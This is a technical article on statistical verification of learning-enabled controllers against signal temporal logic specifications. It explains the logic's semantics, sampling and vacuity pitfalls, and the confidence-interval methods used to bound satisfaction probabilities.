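# Statistical verification of learning-enabled systems against signal temporal logic specifications

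## Learned controllers, runs and signal temporal logic

Statistical verification of a learning-enabled system means running the system many times, checking each run against a precise requirement, and inferring from the results the probability that a new run will meet the requirement. Many researchers call this method statistical model checking. A learning-enabled system has at least one component, such as a controller or a perception module, that was trained on data. Examples include a walking robot that uses a neural network to set its joint torques and a car that uses a trained detector to find pedestrians. The requirement, or specification, is a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on real-valued quantities over bounded time intervals.

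Engineers turned to statistical verification because trained components fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attribute this fragility to highly nonconvex learning problems, differences between training and deployment conditions, and a lack of robustness in the models, in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. Formal verification, which proves from a mathematical model that every run in a stated set meets the specification, struggles with large networks. Statistical verification samples runs instead, so it needs only a system that engineers can run repeatedly.

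### The closed loop and its runs

The plant is the machine or process under control. At each step, sensors measure the plant, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and the command changes what the sensors will measure next. A neural network that does well on separate test inputs can still control the plant badly, because a small error at one step shifts the inputs at every later step. Verification therefore has to cover the whole loop of plant, sensors and controller.

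Lindemann and colleagues write the loop in discrete time. With z for the state of the plant and its surroundings, y for the measurement, u for the command, d for a disturbance and w for sensor noise, it reads:

z(t+1) = f(z(t), u(t), d(t))

y(t) = p(z(t), w(t))

u(t) = π(y(0), …, y(t))

The function f models the physics, p models the sensors, and π is the controller, which may use all measurements up to the present. The loop is learning-enabled when π contains a trained part. The state z can include things the controller does not control, such as the positions of pedestrians.

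*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) includes a small example based on the mountain-car problem, a standard control exercise in which a car has to climb out of a valley to the top of the hill on its right, at position x = 0.6. The car's acceleration depends on the slope, friction and a command from a neural network. The network has two layers, of 25 and 15 neurons, and was trained by trial and error using a numerical reward. Each simulation lasts at most 10 seconds.

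A run is one complete execution of such a loop, recorded as a signal, which is a function that gives the values of the relevant quantities at each moment. Some authors call a run a trajectory, trace or rollout. For the mountain car, the signal has two components, position and velocity.

Randomness can come from the initial state z(0), as when a robot starts from a slightly different posture each time. It can also enter at every step through the disturbance d, such as a gust of wind, or through the sensor noise w, which makes the controller react differently to the same physical situation. In the mountain-car study, the randomness is in the initial state: Zarei and colleagues drew the starting position from a normal distribution with mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.42, and the starting velocity from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.46, keeping both within the permitted range. A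 trained network usually computes the same command from the same measurements and so adds no randomness, but some learned controllers choose their commands at random.

A controller, a distribution for the initial state and distributions for d and w together determine a distribution over runs. One can sample from it without writing it down, by drawing an initial state and running the simulation. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) likewise models the system as a stochastic process, and each realization is an ordinary signal that either satisfies the formula or does not. Retraining the network changes the distribution over runs, even if the physics and the starting states stay the same.

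### Every run, or a random run

One can ask whether every possible run of such a system satisfies the specification. One can also ask for the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run from the stated distribution satisfies the specification.

A single violating run shows that not all runs satisfy the specification, but no finite number of satisfying runs can show that all of them do, unless the system has only finitely many runs. Sampled runs do give direct evidence about the probability that a run satisfies the specification, and often an engineer only needs to know whether that probability is above some threshold. Zarei and colleagues ask whether Pr(σ ⊨ φ) > p, where σ is a run from a random initial state, φ is the specification and σ ⊨ φ means that σ satisfies φ. Their general aim is to check all runs, but they turned to probabilities because the verification tools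 of 2020 could not handle an uncertain initial state together with a network of realistic size.

A controller can violate the specification on some runs and still have a satisfaction probability close to 1. Suppose, hypothetically, that the mountain car fails only from starting positions between −0.501 and −0.500. Under the starting distribution above, the satisfaction probability exceeds 0.999. If the starting position is instead drawn uniformly from −0.51 to −0.49, the probability drops to 0.95. It therefore depends on both the controller and the distribution, and it means little to a reader who doesn't know the distribution. Lindemann and colleagues advise readers to look closely at the distribution, because in some problems it describes real variation, such as changing wind, and in others the tester chose it, for instance by sampling uniformly from a set of allowed inputs.

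### The logic

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL). Older real-time logics, such as metric temporal logic, used propositions that are simply true or false at each moment. STL adds numerical predicates, such as "speed is below 1", so a formula applies directly to a physical signal.

Maler and Ničković applied signal temporal logic to electronic circuits with analog parts, where engineers simulate a design and a program called a monitor checks each simulated behaviour. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, gives an example typical of the field. The absolute value of a signal must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, that value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. They state that checking behaviours one at a time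 catches faults but does not guarantee full correctness.

The grammar of the logic fits on one line:

φ ::= true | f > 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U[a, b] φ

A formula is the constant true, a predicate f > 0, or a combination of shorter formulas using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) or "until" (U[a, b]). The function f can be any function of the signal's current values. For "speed is below 1", f is 1 − speed. The bounds a and b are times measured from the moment the formula is evaluated. The Boolean semantics define whether a run satisfies a formula at time t, with one rule for each case of the grammar. The table also includes "eventually" (F) and "always" (G), which are shorthand. F[a, b] φ stands for true U[a, b] φ, and G[a, b] φ stands for ¬F[a, b] ¬φ.

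| Formula | A run satisfies it at time t when |
|---|---|
| f > 0 | f is positive for the signal's values at t |
| ¬φ | the run does not satisfy φ at t |
| φ ∧ ψ | the run satisfies both φ and ψ at t |
| φ U[a, b] ψ | the run satisfies ψ at some time t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ at every time from t up to but not including t′ |
| F[a, b] φ | the run satisfies φ at some time from t + a to t + b |
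| G[a, b] φ | the run satisfies φ at every time from t + a to t + b |

"Or" and "implies" are also shorthand; φ → ψ means that φ is false or ψ is true. If no time is specified, a run satisfies a formula when it satisfies the formula at time 0.

These conventions are from Zarei and colleagues. Others differ in small ways that can change a verdict. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues uses f ≥ 0 instead of f > 0, so a speed of exactly 1 would pass there and fail here. For "until", the survey also requires φ to still hold at the moment ψ becomes true. Under the rule in the table, a car satisfies "x ≤ 0.6 until x > 0.6" if it starts in the valley and crosses the mark in time. Under the survey's rule no car could satisfy it, because no position is both at most 0.6 and above 0.6. In their 2022 paper, Lindemann and colleagues compare the survey's version with a third, in which φ need not hold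 at the starting moment either. They note that the two can express the same things if one excludes signals that switch infinitely often in a finite time. The choice is harmless as long as the formula is written and checked under the same convention.

### A run checked by hand

Take the specification "reach x above 0.6 within 4 seconds, and keep the speed below 1 throughout". In STL it is

F[0, 4 s] (x > 0.6) ∧ G[0, 4 s] (speed < 1)

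Here is an invented run, with one reading per second:

| t (s) | x | speed | x > 0.6 | speed < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | yes | yes |

Evaluation starts with the predicates, whose values are in the last two columns. The "eventually" half of the formula requires at least one yes in the fourth column, and there is one at t = 4. The "always" half holds because every row of the fifth column is a yes. Since both halves hold, the run satisfies the formula.

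If the speed at t = 3 were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the fifth column would contain a no, so "always" would fail and so would the conjunction, even though the car still gets to the top in time. The verdict would be the same if the speed were 5 or if the car never moved. Boolean semantics don't measure how badly a run misses the specification, so a separate number, the robustness, is used for that.

Boundary values also matter, since the original run would have violated the formula if the car had stopped at exactly x = 0.6. Zarei and colleagues confine the car's position to the range from −1.2 to 0.6 and set the goal as x > 0.6. Taken literally, these conditions cannot both hold, so their simulation presumably counts reaching the top as success.

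Specifications for real tasks nest temporal operators. In the running example of Lindemann and colleagues, a delivery robot must stay out of regions C and D for the first 3 time units. It must also be in region A at some moment between times 1 and 2, and then reach region B within 1 time unit of that moment. As a formula, the second requirement is an "eventually" for B inside an "eventually" for A. Of the six trajectories they draw, one violates the specification and five satisfy it. One of the five barely satisfies it but gets the same verdict as the other four.

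### How long a run has to be

Nested operators also determine how much of a run one must record before the formula has a definite answer. That length is the formula's horizon, computed from the inside out. A predicate needs only the present value, so its horizon is 0. "Not" leaves the horizon unchanged. "And", "or" and "implies" take the longer of their two parts' horizons. A temporal operator with a window from a to b adds b to the horizon of what is inside it.

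The formula G[0, 10 s] (a → F[0, 2 s] b) means "always in 0 to 10 s, a is followed by b within 2 s". The inner "eventually" has a horizon of 2 s, as does the implication, and the outer "always" adds 10 s, for a total of 12 s. This allows for a happening at 10 s and b following as late as 12 s. For the delivery robot, the two parts of the formula need 3 and 2 + 1 = 3 time units, so a run of 3 time units is enough. An operator with no upper time bound has no finite horizon, and Lindemann and colleagues restrict their survey to formulas in which every window is bounded.

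Stopping a recording early can produce false violations or false passes. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) uses a common convention that cuts every window off at the end of the recording. Suppose the recording for the 12-second formula stops at 10 s, with a at 9.5 s and b due at 11 s. The monitor finds no b in the shortened window and reports a violation that a full run would not show. With the same cutoff, a car that speeds up at 11 s wrongly passes "speed below 1 for 12 s". Both kinds of error affect the count of passes, and no statistical method applied afterwards can detect them.

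### What happens between samples

Most physical signals are continuous, but a simulator or data logger records their values only at separate instants. In the run above, the speed is 0.8 at t = 2 and 0.9 at t = 3. If the speed can change by 0.5 per second, it could have climbed to 1.1 at t = 2.6 and returned to 0.9 by t = 3, and the five recorded points would still satisfy the specification.

*Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) gives conditions under which, despite such gaps, the continuous signal satisfies a formula if its samples do. The signal's rate of change must be bounded, and the samples must satisfy the formula by a margin larger than the signal can change between one sample and the next. With the same limit of 0.5 per second, suppose the logger takes a reading every 0.1 s and none exceeds 0.9. Every instant is within 0.05 s of a reading, so the speed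 never exceeds 0.925.

The samples must also be dense enough for the time windows in the formula. With one reading per second, the window from 0.2 s to 0.3 s after a reading contains no samples. Under the discrete-time definitions that Fainekos and Pappas use, "eventually" is false over an empty window and "always" is true over one, regardless of what the plant did during that time.

A coarse sampling rate can even change what a time bound means. In *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use a heart model in which a ventricular activation must follow each atrial activation after 180 to 240 ms. In their example, the atrial signal crosses its threshold at 625 ms and the ventricular signal crosses its own about 210 ms later, which meets the requirement. They convert times to sampling steps by dividing by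 the step length and rounding down. With 1 ms steps, the window stays at 180 to 240 ms. With 100 ms steps, the same rule would change it to steps 1 to 2, or 100 to 200 ms, and a bound such as "within 80 ms" would cover only the current step.

Roop and colleagues prove that the discrete and continuous verdicts agree when the signal is constant between sampling steps. A digital device that emits one value per step meets this condition exactly, while a moving robot only comes closer to meeting it as the steps get finer. The theory is harder for nested operators. For metric temporal logic, on which STL builds, the main results of *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (Furia and Rossi, 2009) cover "flat" formulas, which have no temporal operator inside another and so do not include "a is followed by b".

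This is a problem when someone reads the result as a claim about the physical machine. It doesn't affect a claim about a simulation that moves in discrete steps, since there is nothing between the steps to miss.

### Satisfaction without the event

An implication is false only when its premise holds and its conclusion does not, so the formula G[0, 5 s] (request → F[0, 10 s] response) is true of any run in which no request occurs during the first 5 seconds. Such a run satisfies the formula vacuously, and Dokhanchi and colleagues do not consider it a useful test. To find these runs, they write a second formula for each implication, which is true when the premise never holds during the period in which it could affect the verdict. A run that satisfies this second formula is vacuous.

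The stretch of time is the sum of the windows around the premise. For the request, it is 0 to 5 s. If a premise is inside an "always" from 4 to 6 s, and that "always" is inside another from 1 to 2 s, the stretch is 5 to 8 s. A premise that holds only at other times does not count.

Sometimes the formula itself is at fault. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise this sentence: at some time in the first 30 seconds the vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One of them answered

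F[0, 30 s] (speed > 100 → G[0, 20 s] (speed > 100))

This formula is true of every possible signal. If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication holds at that moment because its premise is false, and "eventually" requires only one such moment. A car that never moves therefore satisfies the formula. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, the implication holds at time 0 because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds. Replacing the arrow with "and" would make the formula match the sentence. Sampling cannot reveal the error, because every run of every controller would satisfy the formula.

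Training may also lead a learned controller to satisfy a specification vacuously, by steering the system away from the premise. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) illustrates this with FrozenLake, a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. The example uses a related logic without time bounds and adds the requirement that if the agent ever visits a square labelled "act", it must later visit one labelled "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves, one passing through "act" and then "reset" and the other avoiding "act". Both satisfy the specification with probability 1 and earn the same reward, so neither the probability nor the reward distinguishes them.

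Bacchiani tests a route by supposing that "reset" is impossible, which turns the clause into "never visit act". If the route still passes, it did not depend on the clause.

Avoiding "act" may be a good way to behave. If the controller alone decides whether the premise occurs, both in testing and in use, a vacuous pass is a real pass. But if something else can make the premise occur, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, a thousand runs without a pedestrian give no information about how the car would respond to one.

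A simple precaution is to count the runs in which the premise occurs. "The premise occurs" is itself an STL formula, so checking it on each run takes almost no extra computation. If all of 1,000 runs satisfy the specification and the premise occurs in 12 of them, the evidence about the response comes from those 12.

### Independent runs and confidence

The statistical analysis uses only the monitor's verdict on whether each run satisfies the formula. Zarei and colleagues score a run 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, then add up the scores. However complicated the car, the network and the formula are, the scores resemble repeated tosses of one biased coin whose probability of heads is the satisfaction probability.

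The comparison holds only if the runs are independent draws from the same distribution. Runs are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for another. Independence fails when each run starts where the previous one ended, or when a fault in the random number generator makes runs repeat. In field tests, dependence can be harder to notice. A hundred drives on one foggy morning all take place in the same weather, so for some purposes they are closer to one draw than to a hundred.

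Even when runs are independent, a batch of them can be misleading. A controller that satisfies its specification with probability 0.9 has about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a violation, and a tester who sees only that batch might think it flawless. No procedure based on a finite number of runs can rule out such luck, but a good one keeps the probability of a wrong statement below a limit that the tester sets beforehand.

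A confidence level is the guaranteed minimum frequency with which a procedure gives a correct statement over repeated use. Suppose a procedure with a confidence level of 0.99 reports that the satisfaction probability is above 0.9. If many testers applied the procedure, each to a fresh batch of runs, at most about one in a hundred would get a false statement. Some authors quote the complement, 0.01 here, and call it the significance level.

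The 0.9 refers to the next run, which may fail with a probability of up to one in ten. The 0.99 is the confidence that the batch already collected was typical enough to support that claim. Collecting more runs can raise the confidence in a statement about the controller, but it does not make the controller safer. The statement also does not identify which run will fail. Lindemann and colleagues explain, for a robot under test, that guarantees of this type hold on average over runs and not for any individual run.

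## Estimating the satisfaction probability from a fixed number of runs

The simplest way to test a controller is to fix the number of runs in advance, carry out all of them and count how many satisfy the specification. Let N be the number of runs, K the number that satisfy the specification, and q the unknown satisfaction probability. As before, p is the threshold that q must exceed.

### From verdicts to a count

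With each run scored 1 or 0 as before, K is the sum of N scores, each of which is 1 with probability q. If the runs are independent, K has a binomial distribution:

Pr(K = k) = C(N, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(N − k)

The product q^k · (1 − q)^(N − k) is the probability of one particular sequence of k satisfying and N − k violating runs, and C(N, k) is the number of such sequences. With three runs and q = 0.9, the probability of exactly two satisfying runs is 3 · 0.81 · 0.1 = 0.243.

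Legay and Delahaye (2010) warn in *Statistical Model Checking* that the method fails if some choices in the system have no probabilities attached. For example, if a simulator allows a pedestrian to turn left or right but doesn't specify the probability of each, there is no single q to estimate.

The natural estimate of q is the pass rate, K/N. Its average over many batches is q, and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/N). For q = 0.9 and N = 100, the standard deviation is 0.03, so pass rates of 0.87 and 0.93 would both be unsurprising. Testers report a confidence interval to show how far off the estimate may be. The interval is a range whose lower and upper limits are computed from K and N by a fixed rule.

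The coverage of such a rule is the probability that its interval contains q. K has only N + 1 possible values, so one can calculate the coverage exactly for any given q and N by adding up the binomial probabilities of the values whose intervals contain q.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated confidence level for every q between 0 and 1. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that many popular methods reach that level only on average over all values of q. An average guarantee is little help to someone testing one controller, because the controller's q may be among the values with poor coverage.

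### What "95% confidence that the probability exceeds 0.99" means

The 95% means that, whatever the true q, the procedure produces a false claim of this kind from at most 5% of batches. The controller's q is a fixed number, so the 95% is not the probability that q is above 0.99.

If 285 of 300 runs satisfy the specification, the pass rate is 95%. The 15 violations are strong evidence that the satisfaction probability q is below 0.99, because a controller with q = 0.99 would violate the specification in only about 3 of 300 runs.

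The probability that q exceeds 0.99, given the test result, is a Bayesian posterior probability. It depends on what one believed about q before the test, so it is not the same as the 95% confidence level. Suppose a company tests 1,000 controllers, of which 900 have q = 0.985 and 100 have q = 0.999, and declares q > 0.99 for each one that completes 299 runs without a violation. About 10 of the weaker controllers and 74 of the stronger ones will do so. The company makes a false statement in about 10 of 1,000 tests, well below the 5% limit. But about 10 of its 84 declarations are false, so someone who picks an approved controller at random has a 12% chance of getting one with q = 0.985. If fewer of the initial 1,000 controllers had q = 0.999, that chance would be higher, but the confidence level would still be 95%.

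### Runs without a violation

The figure of 299 comes from a short calculation. If q is at most p, the probability that all N runs satisfy the specification is q^N, which is at most p^N. A tester who declares "q exceeds p" only after N satisfying runs out of N therefore makes a false declaration with probability at most p^N. To keep this below the significance level α, N has to be large enough that

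p^N ≤ α, or equivalently N ≥ ln α / ln p

| Threshold p | Tolerated failure rate | Runs at α = 0.05 | Runs at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For p near 1, −ln p is almost equal to 1 − p, so N is roughly ln(1/α)/(1 − p). At α = 0.05 this is about 3 divided by the tolerated failure rate, so ruling out rare failures by plain sampling takes many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of runs by only about half.

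The test limits the risk of approving a bad controller, but a good one can still fail it. A controller with q = 0.999 violates the specification one-tenth as often as the 0.99 threshold allows, but still has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 299 runs. With q = 0.995, that chance is 78%. A failed test therefore does not establish that q is below 0.99.

Legay and Delahaye describe a plan that controls both errors. The tester chooses two probabilities, p₁ below the threshold and p₀ above it, then finds the smallest number of runs N, and the number of violations to permit, so that a controller that satisfies the specification with probability p₁ rarely passes and one with probability p₀ rarely fails. Either answer is acceptable between p₁ and p₀, which they call the indifference region. With p₁ = 0.99, p₀ = 0.999 and a limit of 5% on each error, the plan is 628 runs with at most 2 violations.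 This takes about twice as many runs as before, but a controller at 0.999 now fails only 2.6% of the time.

Every plan needs such a gap between p₁ and p₀. The number of runs required grows without limit as the two move closer together, and no finite number would be enough to decide reliably whether a controller exactly at the threshold meets it. The tester also has to fix the plan before testing, because adding runs after seeing a violation changes the error rate.

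### Two intervals with guaranteed coverage

When violations do occur, an interval gives more information than a pass or fail. The simplest sound interval uses a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959:

Pr(K/N − q ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²)

The same bound holds for estimates that are too low by ε or more, so the probability of missing q by at least ε in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). Setting this to α or less gives the number of runs for a chosen half-width ε:

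N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

The interval is then K/N ± ε, cut off at 0 and 1. Many authors name the bound after Hoeffding, who later proved a more general inequality. The bound is convenient because N can be calculated directly from ε and α. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, N is 18,445, and halving the half-width quadruples N.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself. Its lower limit is the value of q at which a count of K or more would have a probability of only α/2. Any smaller q would make the observed count even less likely, so the rule excludes it. The upper limit is the value at which a count of K or fewer would have probability α/2. Both limits are quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters:

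L = B(α/2; K, N − K + 1)

U = B(1 − α/2; K + 1, N − K)

Here B(u; a, b) is the u-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. L is 0 if K = 0, and U is 1 if K = N.

With no violations, the lower limit is (α/2)^(1/N). A tester who needs only a lower limit can assign all of α to it, which gives α^(1/N). Setting this equal to p gives p^N = α, so the run counts in the table above are a special case of Clopper–Pearson. The two-sided interval needs 368 runs instead of 299 to reach a lower limit of 0.99.

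Budde and colleagues calculated that Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs for the half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, a little over half of Okamoto's 18,445. Fewer runs may be enough because the width depends on how many of them satisfy the specification. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the interval is widest when exactly half do, so a tester who has to guarantee a width in advance plans for that case. If 99% of the 9,701 runs satisfy the specification, the half-width is about 0.002.

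Okamoto's bound doesn't reflect this, because it gives the same ε whatever the count. Verification mostly concerns values of q near 1, where the bound is loosest. Suppose every run satisfies the specification and the tester wants a one-sided lower limit of 0.99 at 95% confidence. Clopper–Pearson requires 299 runs, and Okamoto's bound requires 14,979. For a limit of 0.999, they require 2,995 and about 1.5 million.

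Clopper–Pearson is also somewhat conservative. Its coverage can't be exactly 95% for every q because K is a whole number, so the method keeps coverage at 95% or higher. Other sound methods, such as Blyth–Still–Casella and Wang's, give shorter intervals, but Budde and colleagues found them intricate to implement and very slow to compute. They recommend Clopper–Pearson and advise against using Okamoto's bound to estimate probabilities.

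### Why the Wald and Wilson intervals fall short

Most introductory statistics courses teach the Wald interval:

K/N ± z · √((K/N)(1 − K/N)/N), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the distribution of K/N approaches a normal distribution as N grows. For finite N the approximation is imperfect, and it is worst when q is near 0 or 1, where the binomial distribution is lopsided. The interval also uses the observed pass rate to estimate the standard deviation, so a batch without violations gives an estimate of zero.

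If a controller has a satisfaction probability of q = 0.99, all runs in a sample of 50 satisfy the specification with probability 0.61. The Wald interval then shrinks to the single point 1, which excludes 0.99, so its coverage is below 40% at any nominal confidence level. Budde and colleagues measured the same effect for averages, in a small model where a rare but very large value dominates the mean. With 500 runs, a nominal 95% Wald-type interval contained the true mean only 39% of the time.

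The shortfall is smaller on ordinary models. For each of 44 benchmark cases, which again concern averages, they computed 5,000 intervals, using 1,000 runs per interval. Coverage was significantly below 95% in 10 cases, and the lowest was 90.8%.

The Wilson interval avoids the collapse. Its limits are the two values of q that solve

|K/N − q| = z · √(q(1 − q)/N)

so it uses the standard deviation that each candidate q would imply, not the one estimated from the batch. But it still treats the binomial distribution as a normal curve, and its coverage falls below the stated level for some q. Consider 100 runs of a controller with q = 0.9983. A single violation puts the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval at 0.9982, just short of the truth, and more violations push it lower. Since the controller has a 16% chance of at least one violation, the coverage is 84%.

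That error makes a controller look slightly worse than it is. The one-sided Wilson limit can make it look better, which is more dangerous. At 95% confidence and with no violations, the Wilson limit exceeds 0.99 after 268 runs, whereas the exact calculation requires 299. A controller with q = 0.99 completes 268 runs without a violation 6.8% of the time, so the risk of falsely declaring that q exceeds 0.99 is 6.8%, not 5%.

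The four methods look like this for a batch in which 990 of 1,000 runs satisfy the specification:

| Method | 95% interval | Coverage guaranteed for every q |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto | 0.9471 to 1 | yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.9817 to 0.9952 | yes |
| Wilson | 0.9817 to 0.9946 | no |
| Wald | 0.9838 to 0.9962 | no |

Clopper–Pearson is barely wider than Wilson here, so the guarantee costs almost nothing.

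A continuity correction widens the Wilson interval to allow for K being a whole number. Meggendorfer and colleagues listed the corrected interval as sound. Budde and colleagues, a team that includes Meggendorfer and both of those colleagues, class it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly below the stated level when the confidence level is high and q is close to 0 or 1. Their tool, MODES, used the corrected interval by default in one version and switched to Clopper–Pearson in a later one.

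### What the tools use

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. Eight of these tools can estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of the eight use a sound method.

| Default method with a fixed number of runs | Sound | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | yes | COSMOS, UPPAAL SMC |
| Okamoto | yes | C-SMC, Plasma Lab, MODES (earlier version) |
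| Wilson, uncorrected | no | FIG |
| Student's t, a variant of Wald for small samples | no | PRISM |
| Wald | no | SBIP |

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a monitor for a probabilistic version of signal temporal logic that reports Wilson intervals. Quansah and Bonnah simulated 10,000 batches of 100 runs for each of several known probabilities. At a nominal level of 95%, the Wilson interval contained the true probability in 93.6% to 94.1% of batches for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and the Clopper–Pearson interval did so in at least 95.6%. A direct binomial calculation for q = 0.5 gives 94.3% for Wilson, in line with their simulation.

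Quansah and Bonnah argue that a coverage shortfall of one or two percentage points is acceptable where efficiency matters, and they recommend Clopper–Pearson for safety-critical verification. The efficiency argument is weak for learned controllers, because computing either interval takes negligible time compared with simulating the runs. The shortfall can also exceed two points. They simulated probabilities only up to 0.9, but their case studies require 0.99 and 0.999, and the 84% coverage calculated above is for the same batch size of 100. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the 95% intervals contain the true probability in 95% of trials, which is inconsistent with their own simulation results.

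*AgentAssay* (2026), on regression testing for AI agents, has a similar gap between proof and practice. Its proof that verdicts stay within the error limit uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, but the software uses the Wilson interval, which the paper says has similar coverage. The proof doesn't carry over to the Wilson interval, and using Clopper–Pearson in the software would close the gap.

### The Bayesian alternative

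Bayesian estimation gives the probability that q exceeds the threshold, which is what many readers wrongly think a confidence level means. It describes uncertainty about q with a probability distribution. The distribution before the test is the prior, and combining it with the data by Bayes' theorem gives the posterior.

*Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (2017) sets out the standard version. If the prior is uniform, so that all values of q from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, then after s satisfying and f violating runs the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. With N satisfying runs and no violations, it follows that

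Pr(q > p | data) = 1 − p^(N + 1)

For p = 0.99 this reaches 95% at 298 runs, one fewer than the 299 of the earlier calculation. The two numbers are close because the prior is uniform. A more optimistic tester might choose a beta prior with parameters 100 and 1, which has the same effect as adding 99 satisfying runs that nobody carried out, and would then need only 199 real runs. A beta prior with parameters 1 and 2 has the same effect as adding one imagined violation, and raises the number to 471.

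Supporters see the prior as an advantage. According to *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014), earlier Bayesian work aimed to use prior beliefs about the probability and to get steadier estimates for rare events. When batches contain few or no violations, the observed pass rate varies between 1 and slightly below 1, and a prior reduces this variation.

Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for systems in general, though they accept the approach where a prior is known. The run counts above support their caution, since the choice of prior can change the required number of runs by a factor of more than two when the threshold is high and there are no violations, which are the cases that matter most for safety. Any reasonable prior would have little effect on the result from a large batch with many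 violations.

Another option is to put the prior on something engineers know more about than q. Salamati, Soudjani and Zamani (2020), in *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, put it on unknown parameters of a physical model. An engineer may well have grounds for a prior on a sensor's gain, for example. They work out which parameter values would make the satisfaction probability high enough, update the prior with measurements from the real system, and report the posterior probability that the parameters are among those values. The method assumes that the true system belongs to the chosen family of models, and they carry out the computation only for linear systems with normally distributed noise, whereas a loop containing a neural network is usually nonlinear.

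For a trained controller, a prior could also come from its earlier versions. But retraining can raise or lower q, and if it lowers q, a prior based on the old version's good record will make the new version look better than it is. A confidence interval doesn't require a prior, which is a good reason to prefer it when the tester and the reader of the report may disagree about which prior to use.

### Fresh runs

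Every calculation so far assumes that the controller was fixed before the runs. Suppose a team trains 20 controllers, each with q = 0.9, and tests each on 29 runs. Each controller has a 4.7% chance of completing its runs without a violation, which is within the 5% limit, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 62%. If the team keeps that controller and reports its 29 runs as proof that q exceeds 0.9, the claim is false. Running the chosen controller another 29 times and reporting only those runs brings the risk back to 4.7%.

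Reusing the controller's training runs would be at least as bad, because training adjusts the network to do well on those runs.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) build this rule into their method in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*. They train several agents to play games against each other, where each agent has a goal in a temporal logic for finite runs and a required probability of reaching it. After training, they freeze the strategies, collect new runs and compute an interval from Okamoto's bound, so the guarantee holds however the agents learned their strategies. They compared the training methods on 1,000 runs per trained set of strategies to choose which results to present, then took the published figures from 1,000 new runs.

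Adalat and colleagues declare a requirement met only if the whole interval is on the required side of the threshold. In a coin-collecting game, the required probability was 0.4 and the interval ran from 0.460 to 0.546, so the requirement was met. In a harvesting game, the required probability was 0.8 and the estimate was 0.817, but the interval ran from 0.774 to 0.860 and so contained the threshold. They call this kind of result inconclusive and stress that it is not evidence that the requirement fails. If the pass rate stayed at 0.817, raising the lower limit above 0.8 with Okamoto's bound would take about 6,400 runs.

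Both intervals are averages over five separate trainings, so they describe the typical outcome of training. Any one of the five sets of strategies could be better or worse.

### Several specifications on the same runs

A controller usually has to meet several specifications, such as staying in the lane, keeping its distance and arriving on time. A tester can check all of them on the same recorded runs, but each specification's confidence interval has its own risk of error. With ten specifications and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one wrong interval could be as high as 50%.

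The standard correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the allowance. For m specifications and a total risk of α, each interval gets a significance level of α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the total risk stays within α. This holds even if the events are related, which is why Adalat and colleagues can evaluate one set of runs against every agent's goal. With Okamoto's bound the half-width becomes

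ε = √(ln(2m/α) / (2N))

The number of specifications appears only inside a logarithm, so the required number of runs grows slowly as specifications are added. With a threshold of 0.99 and no violations, it rises from 299 for one specification to 528 for ten and 757 for a hundred. The tester can give a larger share to a specification that is harder to settle, but must fix the specifications, the shares and the numbers of runs before the validation runs begin. Writing a specification to fit runs already observed introduces the same selection bias as choosing a controller because its batch happened to go well.

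The published intervals in the games experiment are individual 95% intervals without such a correction. Each is valid on its own, but we cannot be 95% confident that all eight in the table contain their true values.

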